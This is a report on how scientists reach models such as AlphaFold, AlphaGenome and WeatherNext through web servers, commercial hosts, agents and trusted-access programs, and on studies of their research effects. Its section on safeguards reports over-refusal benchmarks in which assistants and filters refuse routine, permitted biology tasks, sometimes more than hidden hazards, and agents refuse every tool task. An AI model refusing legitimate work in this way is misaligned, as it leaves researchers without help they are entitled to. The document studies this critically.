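AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins in other species. It lines up their sequences and looks for amino acids that tend to change together during evolution, a sign that they are close in the folded protein. A neural network then turns these patterns into 3D coordinates. The original installation needed more than 2 terabytes of sequence databases on a local disk, and the search could take longer than running the network.

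ColabFold sends the search to a shared server, which runs MMseqs2, a much faster program. The neural network runs on a GPU that Google lends through Colab, its online notebook service. The user pastes in a sequence, starts the notebook and often has a structure within minutes. Because ColabFold needs so little hardware, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, cite it as an example of what others built on AlphaFold 2.

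The ColabFold notebook suits bench biologists who can follow its instructions, as well as students and laboratories without a GPU. But free GPU sessions end after a while and aren't always available, very long proteins can exceed the memory, and the search server can take only a limited number of queries from each person. The sequence also leaves the user's computer, which some companies don't allow. An analyst with thousands of proteins can install ColabFold on local machines instead.

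Others built this interface from code and weights that Google DeepMind published on terms allowing reuse. The weights first came with a ban on commercial use, which Google DeepMind lifted in January 2022. Google DeepMind doesn't pay for the work or the search server, but it also doesn't control the interface and cannot see the queries.

Other developers may not be as lucky. AlphaFold 2 was far better than its rivals, and some of ColabFold's creators already had a fast search program that solved the model's most inconvenient problem. The developers of a less famous model may publish their code and wait years for anyone to build a usable page for it.

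### Galaxy and commercial hosts

Galaxy is a free platform that lets researchers run scientific programs through web forms. A biologist uploads a file, picks a program, fills in the settings and submits the job, which runs on the site's computers. The largest public sites are in the United States, Europe and Australia. Galaxy Australia has offered AlphaFold 2. Galaxy records every step, so a user can repeat an analysis, send it to a colleague or combine several programs into a workflow.

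This is useful when a structure is only one step in the analysis, for example when a biologist wants to predict the structures of 50 proteins and then compare them. The user doesn't have to move files between websites or write code to connect the programs. But public computers have queues and quotas, and somebody has to write a form for every new model, so the newest ones tend to become available late.

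The companies Tamarind Bio, Neurosnap and Rowan host models built by other laboratories and charge for access. Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap focus on proteins, while Rowan combines chemistry simulations with models of how small molecules bind to proteins. A customer can try several models through one account without installing any of them, and analysts can send jobs by API.

These hosts are especially useful to scientists at small biotechnology companies, who may have a budget but no computing team. Such scientists often can't use free academic services such as AlphaFold Server, which is only for non-commercial research. The hosts can sell access to AlphaFold 2 because its terms allow commercial use, but they can't offer models whose weights have a non-commercial licence.

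Commercial hosts offer little beyond a small free allowance to a university group without money. Customers also depend on the company to stay in business and keep older versions of the models available.

### Who uses AlphaFold

More than 3 million researchers in 190 countries have used the AlphaFold Database, and over a third of them are in low- and middle-income countries, according to TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026). The figures come from an article by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the Google executive James Manyika. A month later, Labcompare reported a total of 3.4 million.

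The category of low- and middle-income countries is very broad. The World Bank's list of middle-income countries then included China, India and Brazil, which all have large research systems, so the category could account for a third of the total even with very little use in the poorest countries. Separate figures for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries would be much more informative.

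People who publish with AlphaFold are a narrower group than people who visit its database. Magaña and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's citation analyses found researchers in low- and middle-income countries underrepresented in both the development and the use of advanced bioinformatics tools. A student who looks up one structure and a laboratory that builds its research around AlphaFold are both users, but only the laboratory is likely to appear in citation data.

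Training may account for part of the difference. BioStruct-Africa, a nonprofit, taught 20 researchers to use AlphaFold in 2024 and 100 in 2025, according to its co-founder in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology* (Nji, 2026). The nonprofit hopes to train and mentor 100 scientists a year for a decade. That is far fewer than 3 million, but these scientists should be much more likely to finish a project than someone who visits the website once. Magaña and colleagues note that one-off workshops rarely produce lasting expertise and that longer mentoring works better.

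### What changed in research

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson did their analysis for the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the analysis independent, but the Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* discloses that it was a commissioned project supported by Google DeepMind. Academic researchers produced the other studies of AlphaFold's effects discussed here.

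Ampudia Vicente and Richardson examined about 5 million publications, along with patents, clinical articles and protein structures, from 2018 to early 2025. They identified AlphaFold 2 users through citations and matched them with other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how each group's output changed over time. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more protein structures than the comparison group. The effect on publications was much smaller, at 2.5% more for individual researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories.

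Some of the 45% may reflect existing differences between researchers who chose to use AlphaFold and those who didn't. Matching can't remove every difference, and the two researchers warn that AlphaFold users may already have been more innovative or better funded. They also found that laboratories using some other recent, non-AI methods in structural biology had gains in publications similar to those of laboratories using AlphaFold 2.

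Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total number of experimental structures after 2021. This finding and the 45% figure can both be right. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold had increased that part of the output by 47%, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

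The kinds of structures scientists solved changed more than the number. In X-ray crystallography, scientists usually need a similar known structure as a starting point for interpreting their measurements, and proteins without a close relative in the archive often had none. By early 2024, among new structures with a reported starting point, more than half of those for such proteins used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% for proteins with a close relative (Hill and Stein). To use a prediction this way, a crystallographer only needs to download a file from the database.

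Sun and colleagues studied whether scientists were choosing less familiar proteins. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of new structures that were unlike anything in the archive had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change occurred mainly in papers citing AlphaFold and for proteins whose predictions had high confidence scores. AlphaFold is therefore a likely cause, though a citation doesn't prove that the prediction shaped the choice of protein.

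Most biologists use structures without producing any, and they are the main audience for a database. Hill and Stein measured the effect on them by comparing proteins instead of people, which avoids bias from who chooses to adopt a tool. Only 8% of about 570,000 well-documented proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for those proteins but a great deal for the rest. After the release, basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. The count excluded papers on determining structures, so the increase came from work in other fields, such as protein function and disease.

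This is the best evidence that the predictions reached their intended audience. Interest in the unsolved proteins was already rising slightly before 2021, but Hill and Stein still found an increase after adjusting for this trend. Sun and colleagues got a similar result with different data. They found that by 2025, papers that drew on structural knowledge were about 5 percentage points more likely to study genes without an experimental structure.

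Drug discovery has not shown the same response. Hill and Stein found no increase in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against proteins with newly predicted structures, although their estimates are imprecise and drug companies don't publish much of this work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but they found no such gain for the researchers and laboratories that used it. Even when an easy interface gives more people the structures, developing a drug still takes years of biology and testing.

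These studies provide little evidence about which interface made the difference, because Google DeepMind released the code and the first part of the database at the same time, and ColabFold followed almost immediately. *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* (Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego, 2025) tried to isolate the database's role and found that studies using the database focused more on applications and involved fewer institutions. Perhaps biologists who can look up a structure no longer need a partner with computing skills, but the comparison was exploratory and can't establish the reason.

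### Whether newcomers benefited

Studies disagree about whether AlphaFold helped less established scientists catch up. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) tracked papers from the world's top 500 universities in 17 leading journals. It divided the universities into four tiers that had each produced about a quarter of the papers before AlphaFold. The lowest tier contained 364 universities. Its share of structural biology papers rose from just over 24% to 30% by 2023, and its share of other protein research rose from 26% to 30%.

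The free database cannot explain the first part of this shift, because the lowest tier began to gain in structural biology after the original AlphaFold appeared in 2018, when there was no database of predictions to search. The database is a more plausible explanation for the change in other protein research, which came after AlphaFold 2. The study doesn't cover universities outside the top 500, where most researchers with little computing power or money probably work.

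*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. Structural biologists didn't publish more papers after AlphaFold 2, but their new projects received 10% more citations. The gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened, and the highly cited ones were twice as likely to incorporate AlphaFold 2 successfully. Lead authors on protein structure papers also became more experienced on average, which suggests that the tool didn't bring in many beginners.

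Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that a 2024 version of Yu's study had found the opposite, a narrower citation gap. The result evidently depends on the data or method, so it shouldn't carry too much weight. It also doesn't directly contradict the university study, since a highly cited scientist may work at a lower-ranked university. Free access probably spread good research across more universities, but there is little evidence that it helped inexperienced scientists or those in the poorest countries catch up.

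### Measuring access

Developers tend to report registrations, API calls and countries because their computers collect these numbers automatically. All three can rise without any scientist getting a useful answer. People register out of curiosity, for a class or after reading the news. The AlphaFold Database doesn't require an account, so counting its users means relying on something like web traffic, which may count a person with two computers twice.

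API calls mostly measure how heavily a few people use a service. An analyst who requests every human protein makes about 20,000 calls, while a biologist who needs one structure to explain an experiment makes one. AlphaGenome's figure of a million requests a day has the same weakness. A count of countries is even less informative, because a single visitor is enough to add a country. The United Nations has 193 members, so a tool that has reached 190 countries and territories can hardly raise its count, however unevenly people use it.

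Citations are a better measure, but they also need care. Google DeepMind reports more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that incorporate elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Because the second number is larger, it must include papers that don't cite AlphaFold but build on others that do. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count about 270,000 such papers, although they could identify the purpose of only 37% of the citations in their data. Industrial use rarely appears in publications.

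Repeat use is a better sign than registrations that people find a tool helpful. A developer could report how many of the people active in the first three months are still active a year later. A heavily advertised web server that registers 10,000 people and keeps 500 of them would have fewer lasting users than a less advertised one that registers 2,000 and keeps 800. The measure works less well for a database, where one visit may answer a biologist's only question, so a short survey asking visitors whether they found what they needed would also help.

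Developers should also find out how many users can't program. The share of people who use the web page instead of the API is a rough guide, but programmers use web pages too. Asking users one optional question about their programming experience would be more accurate. Before launch, a developer can ask ten bench biologists to complete a real task and watch where they get stuck. This costs little and can reveal problems that traffic counts would not show, such as a search box that accepts catalogue numbers but not gene names.

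Reviewers can test whether a tool brings in newcomers by counting results from groups that had never published that kind of work. For AlphaFold, these might be laboratories with no earlier paper on protein structure. The count needs a baseline, because new groups enter every field each year. Reviewers should also check that each group used the tool in its methods and didn't just mention it in the introduction.

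Refused applications show some of the researchers an interface fails to reach. A developer can publish how many applications it refused, why, and from which countries, as well as how long applicants waited. These details can reveal bias in the checks on users, which a total number of approvals would not. The same report should include failed jobs and exhausted quotas, since a researcher whose connection drops halfway through a prediction also gets no answer. Developers also need to survey some non-users, because these records leave out people who read the terms and never apply, such as company scientists facing a non-commercial licence.

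A staged release makes it easier to tell which interface helped. AlphaGenome's API, weights and Atlas came out at different times, unlike AlphaFold 2's code and database. Researchers could count the papers that use AlphaGenome, separating groups that had already published computational work from those that had not. If papers from groups new to computational work rise sharply after September 2026 while papers from the other groups continue on their earlier trend, the Atlas is the most likely reason.

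## Chat assistants, AI agents and consumer apps

Chat assistants could reach the most people, because anyone who can type a question can use them. But they add a second AI model between the user and the scientific model, and that second model can misinterpret the question, the numbers or both. The user may also never learn which model produced the answer, or whether any scientific model ran at all, whereas a geneticist using the Atlas page knows that the numbers come from AlphaGenome.

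Many products for scientists are agents, assistants that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as searching a database and running a program on the results. They use scientific tools through connectors, which link them to outside services, and skills, which are written instructions and scripts for when and how to use each tool.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a researcher asks an agent, "Does rs6983267 change how proteins attach to DNA in the colon?" rs6983267 is a common variant on chromosome 8 that slightly raises the risk of colorectal cancer. It lies in the same region as MYC, a gene involved in many cancers. To answer, the agent has to get five steps right.

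| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong | Could the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | Picks the Atlas, the live model or its own memory | It answers from memory and no scientific model runs | Only if the answer lists the tools used |
| Identify the variant | Converts the name into a chromosome, a position and two letters | It takes the position from an older version of the reference genome | Rarely, because the result looks normal |
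| Choose the settings | Picks a tissue and a type of measurement | It asks about gene expression instead of protein binding | Yes, if the answer states the settings and the user knows the field |
| Read the numbers | Selects a few values from thousands | It misreads the scale, or reports only the largest effect | Only by opening the full results |
| Explain the result | Turns the values into sentences | It presents a prediction as a finding, or a molecular effect as a disease risk | An expert probably could, a patient probably couldn't |

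*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpreting variants, gives an example of the first error. The researchers asked three general models, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to interpret rs6983267. All three gave confident answers that mixed well-known facts about the MYC region with claims about which proteins bind at this exact position. The answers did not distinguish between a protein being present in a tissue and that protein binding differently to the two versions of the DNA, and none mentioned the limits of the model's knowledge. The researchers call this an informal observation. It covers one variant and models that have since been superseded, so it doesn't show how common the error is today.

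The same paper gives the variant's AVI score as 0.570 and calls this a high predicted impact. On the Atlas's published ranking scale, where 10 marks the top 10%, a score of 0.57 would mean that about 88% of all possible variants score at least as high. The 0.570 may be on another scale, such as the raw score before ranking, in which case "high" could be correct. If an assistant passed on only the number and the word "high", its user could not tell whether the description was right.

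AVI would also be the wrong tool for the researcher's question, because it gives each variant a single score regardless of protein. The Atlas's detailed predictions give separate values for each protein. The largest predicted change was 0.206 for SP1 and 0.107 for RAD21, both proteins that attach to DNA.

Agents make fewer of these mistakes with tools carefully built for them. *Paper2Agent* (2025) describes software that turns a research paper and its code into an agent, with AlphaGenome as its first case. A user can ask in plain language which gene a disease-linked variant probably affects, and the agent chooses the species, the length of DNA and the types of measurement. It answered all the test questions correctly, including some that were not in AlphaGenome's tutorials. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did worse even with access to AlphaGenome's code. This is good evidence that a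 purpose-built agent can run the model properly. But AlphaGenome still makes errors, and even an agent that runs it perfectly will explain its wrong predictions as fluently as its correct ones.

Developers can also write skills that make an agent stop and ask the user for missing information. According to Tessl's *science-skills*, an entry in a registry of agent tools, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold skill requires the agent to request a protein's UniProt catalogue number before proceeding if the user has given only its name. This takes the user a minute and prevents the agent from guessing among proteins with similar names. Another skill creates links to the Atlas website, where users can check an answer against the original predictions.

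### The science products of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google offers AlphaGenome through Science Skills, a bundle it announced in *Gemini for Science*. The bundle gives AI agents access to more than 30 biology databases and tools, including the AlphaGenome API, the AlphaFold Database and UniProt. Google designed it mainly for Antigravity, its agent platform, and added the Atlas as a skill in September 2026.

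To use the AlphaGenome skill, a biologist installs Antigravity, adds the Science plugin from a menu and gets an API key, according to Google DeepMind's instructions. None of this requires programming, but it is more work than opening the Atlas in a browser. The agent is more useful for a job with several steps, such as finding the variants linked to a disease, scoring them and looking up the affected genes. The skill sends its queries to the ordinary API, so the ban on commercial use still applies.

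The skill also works in other companies' agents. *Alphagenome Single Variant Analysis*, an entry in the independent directory Claude Code Marketplaces, describes how the skill connects Claude to AlphaGenome and lists about 1,400 installations. The API has about 9,000 users, so probably only a minority of users reach AlphaGenome through agents so far. The comparison is rough, because one person can install a skill twice or never use it.

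*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) launched Anthropic's app for scientists. The user talks to one coordinating agent, which has more than 60 skills and connectors for genomics and other fields. The app runs on a Mac or Linux computer, or on a remote machine such as a university's computing cluster. Each result comes with a record of how the agent produced it, which users can check for errors such as a wrong tissue or genome version if they know enough to understand the record.

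OpenAI has a Life Sciences Research plugin for Codex, its coding agent, and a separate workspace called Rosalind Workbench. At launch, the Workbench had ready-made procedures for checking raw sequencing data and measuring RNA in tissues or single cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, people can use the Workbench without access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's specialized biology models. The plugin doesn't include access to these models either, so scientists have to apply separately to use them, although they are the models best suited to using the tools.

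### Weather forecasts for a mass audience

WeatherNext, Google's family of weather models, has reached far more people than any biology model. Google announced WeatherNext 2 in November 2025. It starts from the current state of the atmosphere and produces hundreds of possible forecasts, each in less than a minute on a single AI chip. If 70% of the forecasts show rain in Paris on Thursday, the chance of rain is roughly 70%.

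At launch, Google said it had used the model to improve forecasts in Search, the Gemini assistant and the Pixel weather app, and would soon do so in Google Maps. Other companies can put the forecasts in their apps through Google's Weather API. Researchers can get the detailed forecast data from Earth Engine and BigQuery, two Google services for analyzing large datasets. Google also opened an early-access program for customers who want to run the model themselves on its cloud. An electricity company can use hundreds of forecast scenarios to plan for a drop in wind power, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain.

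Weather forecasts suit a mass audience partly because people can see the next day whether a forecast was right. After a few months, regular users have a fair idea of how far to trust the app. Google can also compare every forecast with weather station measurements and correct a model that is getting worse. By contrast, a person who receives a worrying score for a genetic variant may wait 30 years for the disease to appear. Even then, one case would be weak evidence of the score's accuracy, because most diseases have many causes.

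Acting on a variant score can also be riskier than acting on a weather forecast. A wrong forecast is usually a minor inconvenience, and people can understand a temperature without expert help. But a variant score can look like a diagnosis, and someone might demand surgery or skip a screening test because of it. Misuse is also a smaller concern for weather, because newspapers, broadcasters and websites have long published forecasts, so a better one gives an attacker little new information.

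Hurricanes and floods are an exception, because a missed storm can kill people before they learn that the forecast was wrong. App users still need warnings from national weather services for these events.

### Questions about one's own DNA

Consumer DNA testing companies often let customers download their raw data, a file that lists the person's DNA letters at several hundred thousand positions. A customer can paste a line from the file into an assistant and ask what it means. An agent with the AlphaGenome skill could then run the model or look up the variant. Google DeepMind states on its Atlas page that AlphaGenome is not validated or approved for any clinical use, but a person who gets the prediction from an assistant may never see that page.

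The raw data may be wrong. In 2018, Tandy-Connor and colleagues at the testing company Ambry Genetics rechecked variants that patients had found in their consumer data, and in 40% of cases the patient did not have the variant. Even a perfect prediction about a variant is useless to someone who doesn't have it. Consumer files also often use an older version of the reference genome than AlphaGenome does, so an agent can easily look up the wrong position.

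High scores are also common. A healthy person's genome has 4 to 5 million variants. If only one in 1,000 had an AVI score above 20, an assistant could still truthfully describe more than 4,000 of them as in the top 1% for predicted impact. A geneticist can use a patient's symptoms to narrow the list, but this isn't possible for a healthy customer.

False reassurance could do more harm than a false alarm. Someone with a family history of cancer might take a low score as a reason not to see a doctor, even if the variant is in an enhancer, where AlphaGenome is weakest.

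Little published evidence shows how many people ask assistants about their own variants, or what they do after reading the answer. The test in the ARGUS paper shows that general models can sound certain about a variant without good reason, but it didn't involve patients. Until researchers study this use directly, the safest course is for an assistant to explain what the gene does, say that a clinical laboratory must confirm the variant, and recommend a doctor or genetic counselor, none of which requires giving an AVI score.

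### How safeguards block legitimate biologists

General assistants can provide information about viruses and toxins as well as human genes, so their developers add two kinds of safeguards. A filter, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, screens requests and answers, and the assistant itself is trained to decline some tasks. Either can block harmless requests from scientists.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a new classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, but the classifier still diverts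 questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

The company defends this caution by pointing out that good and bad uses can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Scientific credentials don't guarantee safe use either. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026).

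BioTIER, a test from the nonprofit SecureBio, measures whether models refuse the right questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain a high-risk pathogen. Models should refuse these for all ordinary users, including scientists.
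- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on topics such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, some of which come close to a risky subject. Models should always answer these.

The team gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, and three other AI models judged whether each reply contained what the prompt had asked for. On the two sets of prompts that the public should not get answers to, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the harmless prompts that these two refused were close to a dangerous topic.

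Strict safeguards and mistaken refusals therefore tend to go together, but not always. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes an exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to which Google appears to have added a new filter during the study. The model's refusals of risky prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its answers to harmless ones barely changed. Over the same weeks, refusals fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 points for Grok 4.20. A laboratory that relies on one assistant may find that a task that worked in May fails in July, or the reverse.

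SecureBio concludes that mistaken refusals are a problem in only a minority of models. That is probably true for students and the public, but it understates the problem for working biologists. The harmless prompts in BioTIER are mostly short and conceptual. The test also counts refusals of the 149 dual-use prompts as correct, because an ordinary account doesn't show whether its owner is a virologist. If a virologist without special access asked those questions, a model could refuse to answer all of them without lowering its score.

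Tests with realistic research tasks give much worse results. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

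This is probably because the filters react to wording. One routine task asked for small proteins that would bind a cobra toxin, useful for developing antivenom, but the word "toxin" could trigger a filter. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent could discover that it was toxic only by examining the attached file. The researchers don't regard every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, since some of the tasks could have harmful uses. But a filter that stops more published research than concealed hazards is bad at identifying dangerous requests.

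Refusal rates alone can also be misleading. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target. In one task, the target was a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. The team also calculated how well each model told the risky versions from the harmless ones, using a standard measure:

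J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the risky requests.

For an agent, one refusal can end the job. If each step of a ten-step analysis has an independent 5% chance of refusal, the agent will finish only about 60% of the time. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which agents had to use AlphaFold 3 and ProteinMPNN, a program that designs protein sequences. Three of the six models refused every task, even though the tools were available and worked.

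A scientist who uses AlphaGenome or another tool through an assistant depends on what both the tool's developer and the assistant's developer allow. Developers of scientific models can reduce this dependence by also offering direct access, such as an API or a web page, so that scientists can continue their projects if an assistant refuses to help.

### The labs' trusted-access programs

Anthropic and OpenAI loosen safeguards for biologists who pass a review. OpenAI has two main routes. The program for its ordinary models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, accepts applications only from organizations. GPT-Rosalind has a separate application and two tiers, Discovery and Research.

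| Program | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose mission includes the proposed research | OpenAI's ordinary models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with a business agreement | A Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday work, with stricter monitoring than Research |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set |
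| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities, through their lead scientist | GPT-Rosalind without API access |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a research preview. According to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model became available to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. University laboratories outside the United States can't use the academic plan, so they need an institution with a business agreement. Independent researchers and amateur biologists have no obvious way to get access.

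Approved organizations also take on a lot of work. Under the terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research, a customer must have a named person responsible for insider threats and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover certain legal claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can end access at any time without a refund. A laboratory of five people doesn't have the lawyers and security staff that a drug company already has to handle these obligations.

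Scientists who have been through OpenAI's approval process may still be unable to see GPT-Rosalind. According to a checklist on OpenAI's help page, an administrator may not have accepted the terms, activated the model or given the scientist permission to use it. Approval of one laboratory doesn't cover the rest of its university, and companies can't build GPT-Rosalind into products for their own customers. OpenAI acknowledges, in a help page on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

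Anthropic expanded access more slowly. In August 2026 the company wrote in *Expanding support for scientists* that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being, while scientists in other fields could use Fable. It was working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to its more powerful Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic also offered grants for rare disease research, and according to *Rare disease research grants*, projects affected by the biology filters could be eligible for exemptions.

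Neither company's program pages give the number of applicants, the share rejected or the usual wait. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the programs restore access for most of the biologists the filters block, or mainly for large institutions that already have contracts.

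## Restrictions that protect a business: AlphaFold 3 and licence terms

Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 to protect a business, as one of its executives openly said, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict biological uses of their models mainly to prevent misuse. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and ligands. Many drugs are ligands, so predicting how they attach to proteins is valuable to drug companies. One of those companies is Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company. Demis Hassabis runs both, according to Fortune (2024).

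### A paper without code

*Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on May 8, 2024. The paper describes the method in pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a person can read but a computer can't run. The developers didn't release the code or the weights with the paper.

Outsiders could run the model only through AlphaFold Server, which was free for non-commercial research but limited each person to ten jobs a day. Users also had to pick ligands from a fixed list of common biological molecules, so a chemist couldn't enter a new drug candidate. By contrast, AlphaFold 2's code was public, which let other scientists build ColabFold within weeks.

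### The case for protecting Isomorphic

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, said the company wanted to give scientists access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Isomorphic has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. If those companies could download Isomorphic's best model for free, they would have less reason to pay for its help.

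Google DeepMind's restricted release was still more useful to researchers than publishing nothing. A cell biologist could predict a protein complex in a browser, free and without a GPU, and competitors could study the pseudocode. *Nature* defended its decision to publish the paper on similar grounds in an editorial. The editors argued that private companies fund most of the world's research and don't publish it in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should work with companies to get more of it reviewed.

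The commercial argument has a weakness, though, because a rival with AlphaFold 3 would still have needed the chemists, experiments and clinical trials that make up most of drug development. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted by the biotechnology news outlet GEN, warned that a better structure doesn't lead directly to a drug. It can't show whether a molecule is toxic or will survive in the bloodstream.

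### The scientists' objections

Ten scientists, including Wankowicz, Beltrao and ColabFold co-creator Sergey Ovchinnikov, wrote an open letter to *Nature* titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company getting the prestige of a *Nature* paper without letting other scientists reproduce the results. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

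*Nature*'s policy requires authors to make their code available to readers. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, another of the ten, had peer-reviewed the paper. He asked for the code several times but never got it. He told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they didn't send him the revised version to review.

Dunbrack told GEN that the server was adequate for some users, such as a cell biologist who is interested in one pair of proteins and could enter a few jobs by hand. But scientists who develop or test prediction methods need to run thousands of jobs, and he called the release "a big step backwards" for them.

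The size of the developers' own tests supports Dunbrack's point. They evaluated AlphaFold 3 on 8,856 recently solved structures. At ten jobs a day, one person would have needed almost two and a half years to repeat that test, even at one job per structure. The paper also reports that predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets keep improving as the model makes more attempts, up to 1,000 for a single complex. At one attempt per job, 1,000 attempts would have taken 100 days.

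A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* called the complaint ridiculous. Google had by then raised the limit to 20 jobs a day, and the commenter noted that a dozen students could run about 7,000 structures a month. That would have been enough to check many of the claims about proteins and DNA.

More accounts would not have helped with drugs, because every account had the same list of allowed molecules. In the paper's drug-binding test, 4.4% of predictions had part of the ligand in mirror image, an error that can make a structure useless for drug design. Chemists would want to know how often this happens with their own molecules, but they couldn't test those on the server.

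Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, said that after AlphaFold 2 came out, many researchers studied where it succeeds and fails, but they couldn't do the same for AlphaFold 3 without its weights. He also accused *Nature* of a double standard, since it expects academics to provide their code.

### *Nature*'s reply and the November release

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the journal's policy allows exceptions. The editors consider several factors, including biosecurity, and may accept pseudocode instead of code. Google DeepMind had assessed the model's risks in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), but Kohli's stated reason for the restrictions was commercial. Johnson argued in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024) that the company could have posted the paper as a preprint or blog post until it was ready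 to release the code.

Johnson's argument is convincing. Google DeepMind was entitled to keep its code, but *Nature* didn't have to publish the paper on those terms. The editors could at least have insisted that reviewers get a confidential, working copy. That would hardly have harmed Isomorphic's business, and readers would have known that someone outside the company had tested the main claims.

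Within weeks of publication, Kohli and Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. Google DeepMind did so on November 11, 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists could get the weights, and they had to apply, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

Two weeks later, Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024) in *Nature* linked the code to the paper. The release contained the code for running the model but not for training it.

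Google DeepMind has since loosened some of the restrictions. The code originally had a non-commercial licence, but by June 2026 the model's code page listed Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The weights are still for non-commercial use only.

AlphaFold Server now accepts 30 jobs a day, but users can still only choose ligands from a fixed list. Google DeepMind also bars them from putting the server's predictions into docking or screening tools, which test how well candidate drugs fit a protein. The ban protects Isomorphic, but it also restricts drug research by university chemists with no commercial plans.

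### The independent versions

Several groups used the published description to build their own versions of AlphaFold 3.

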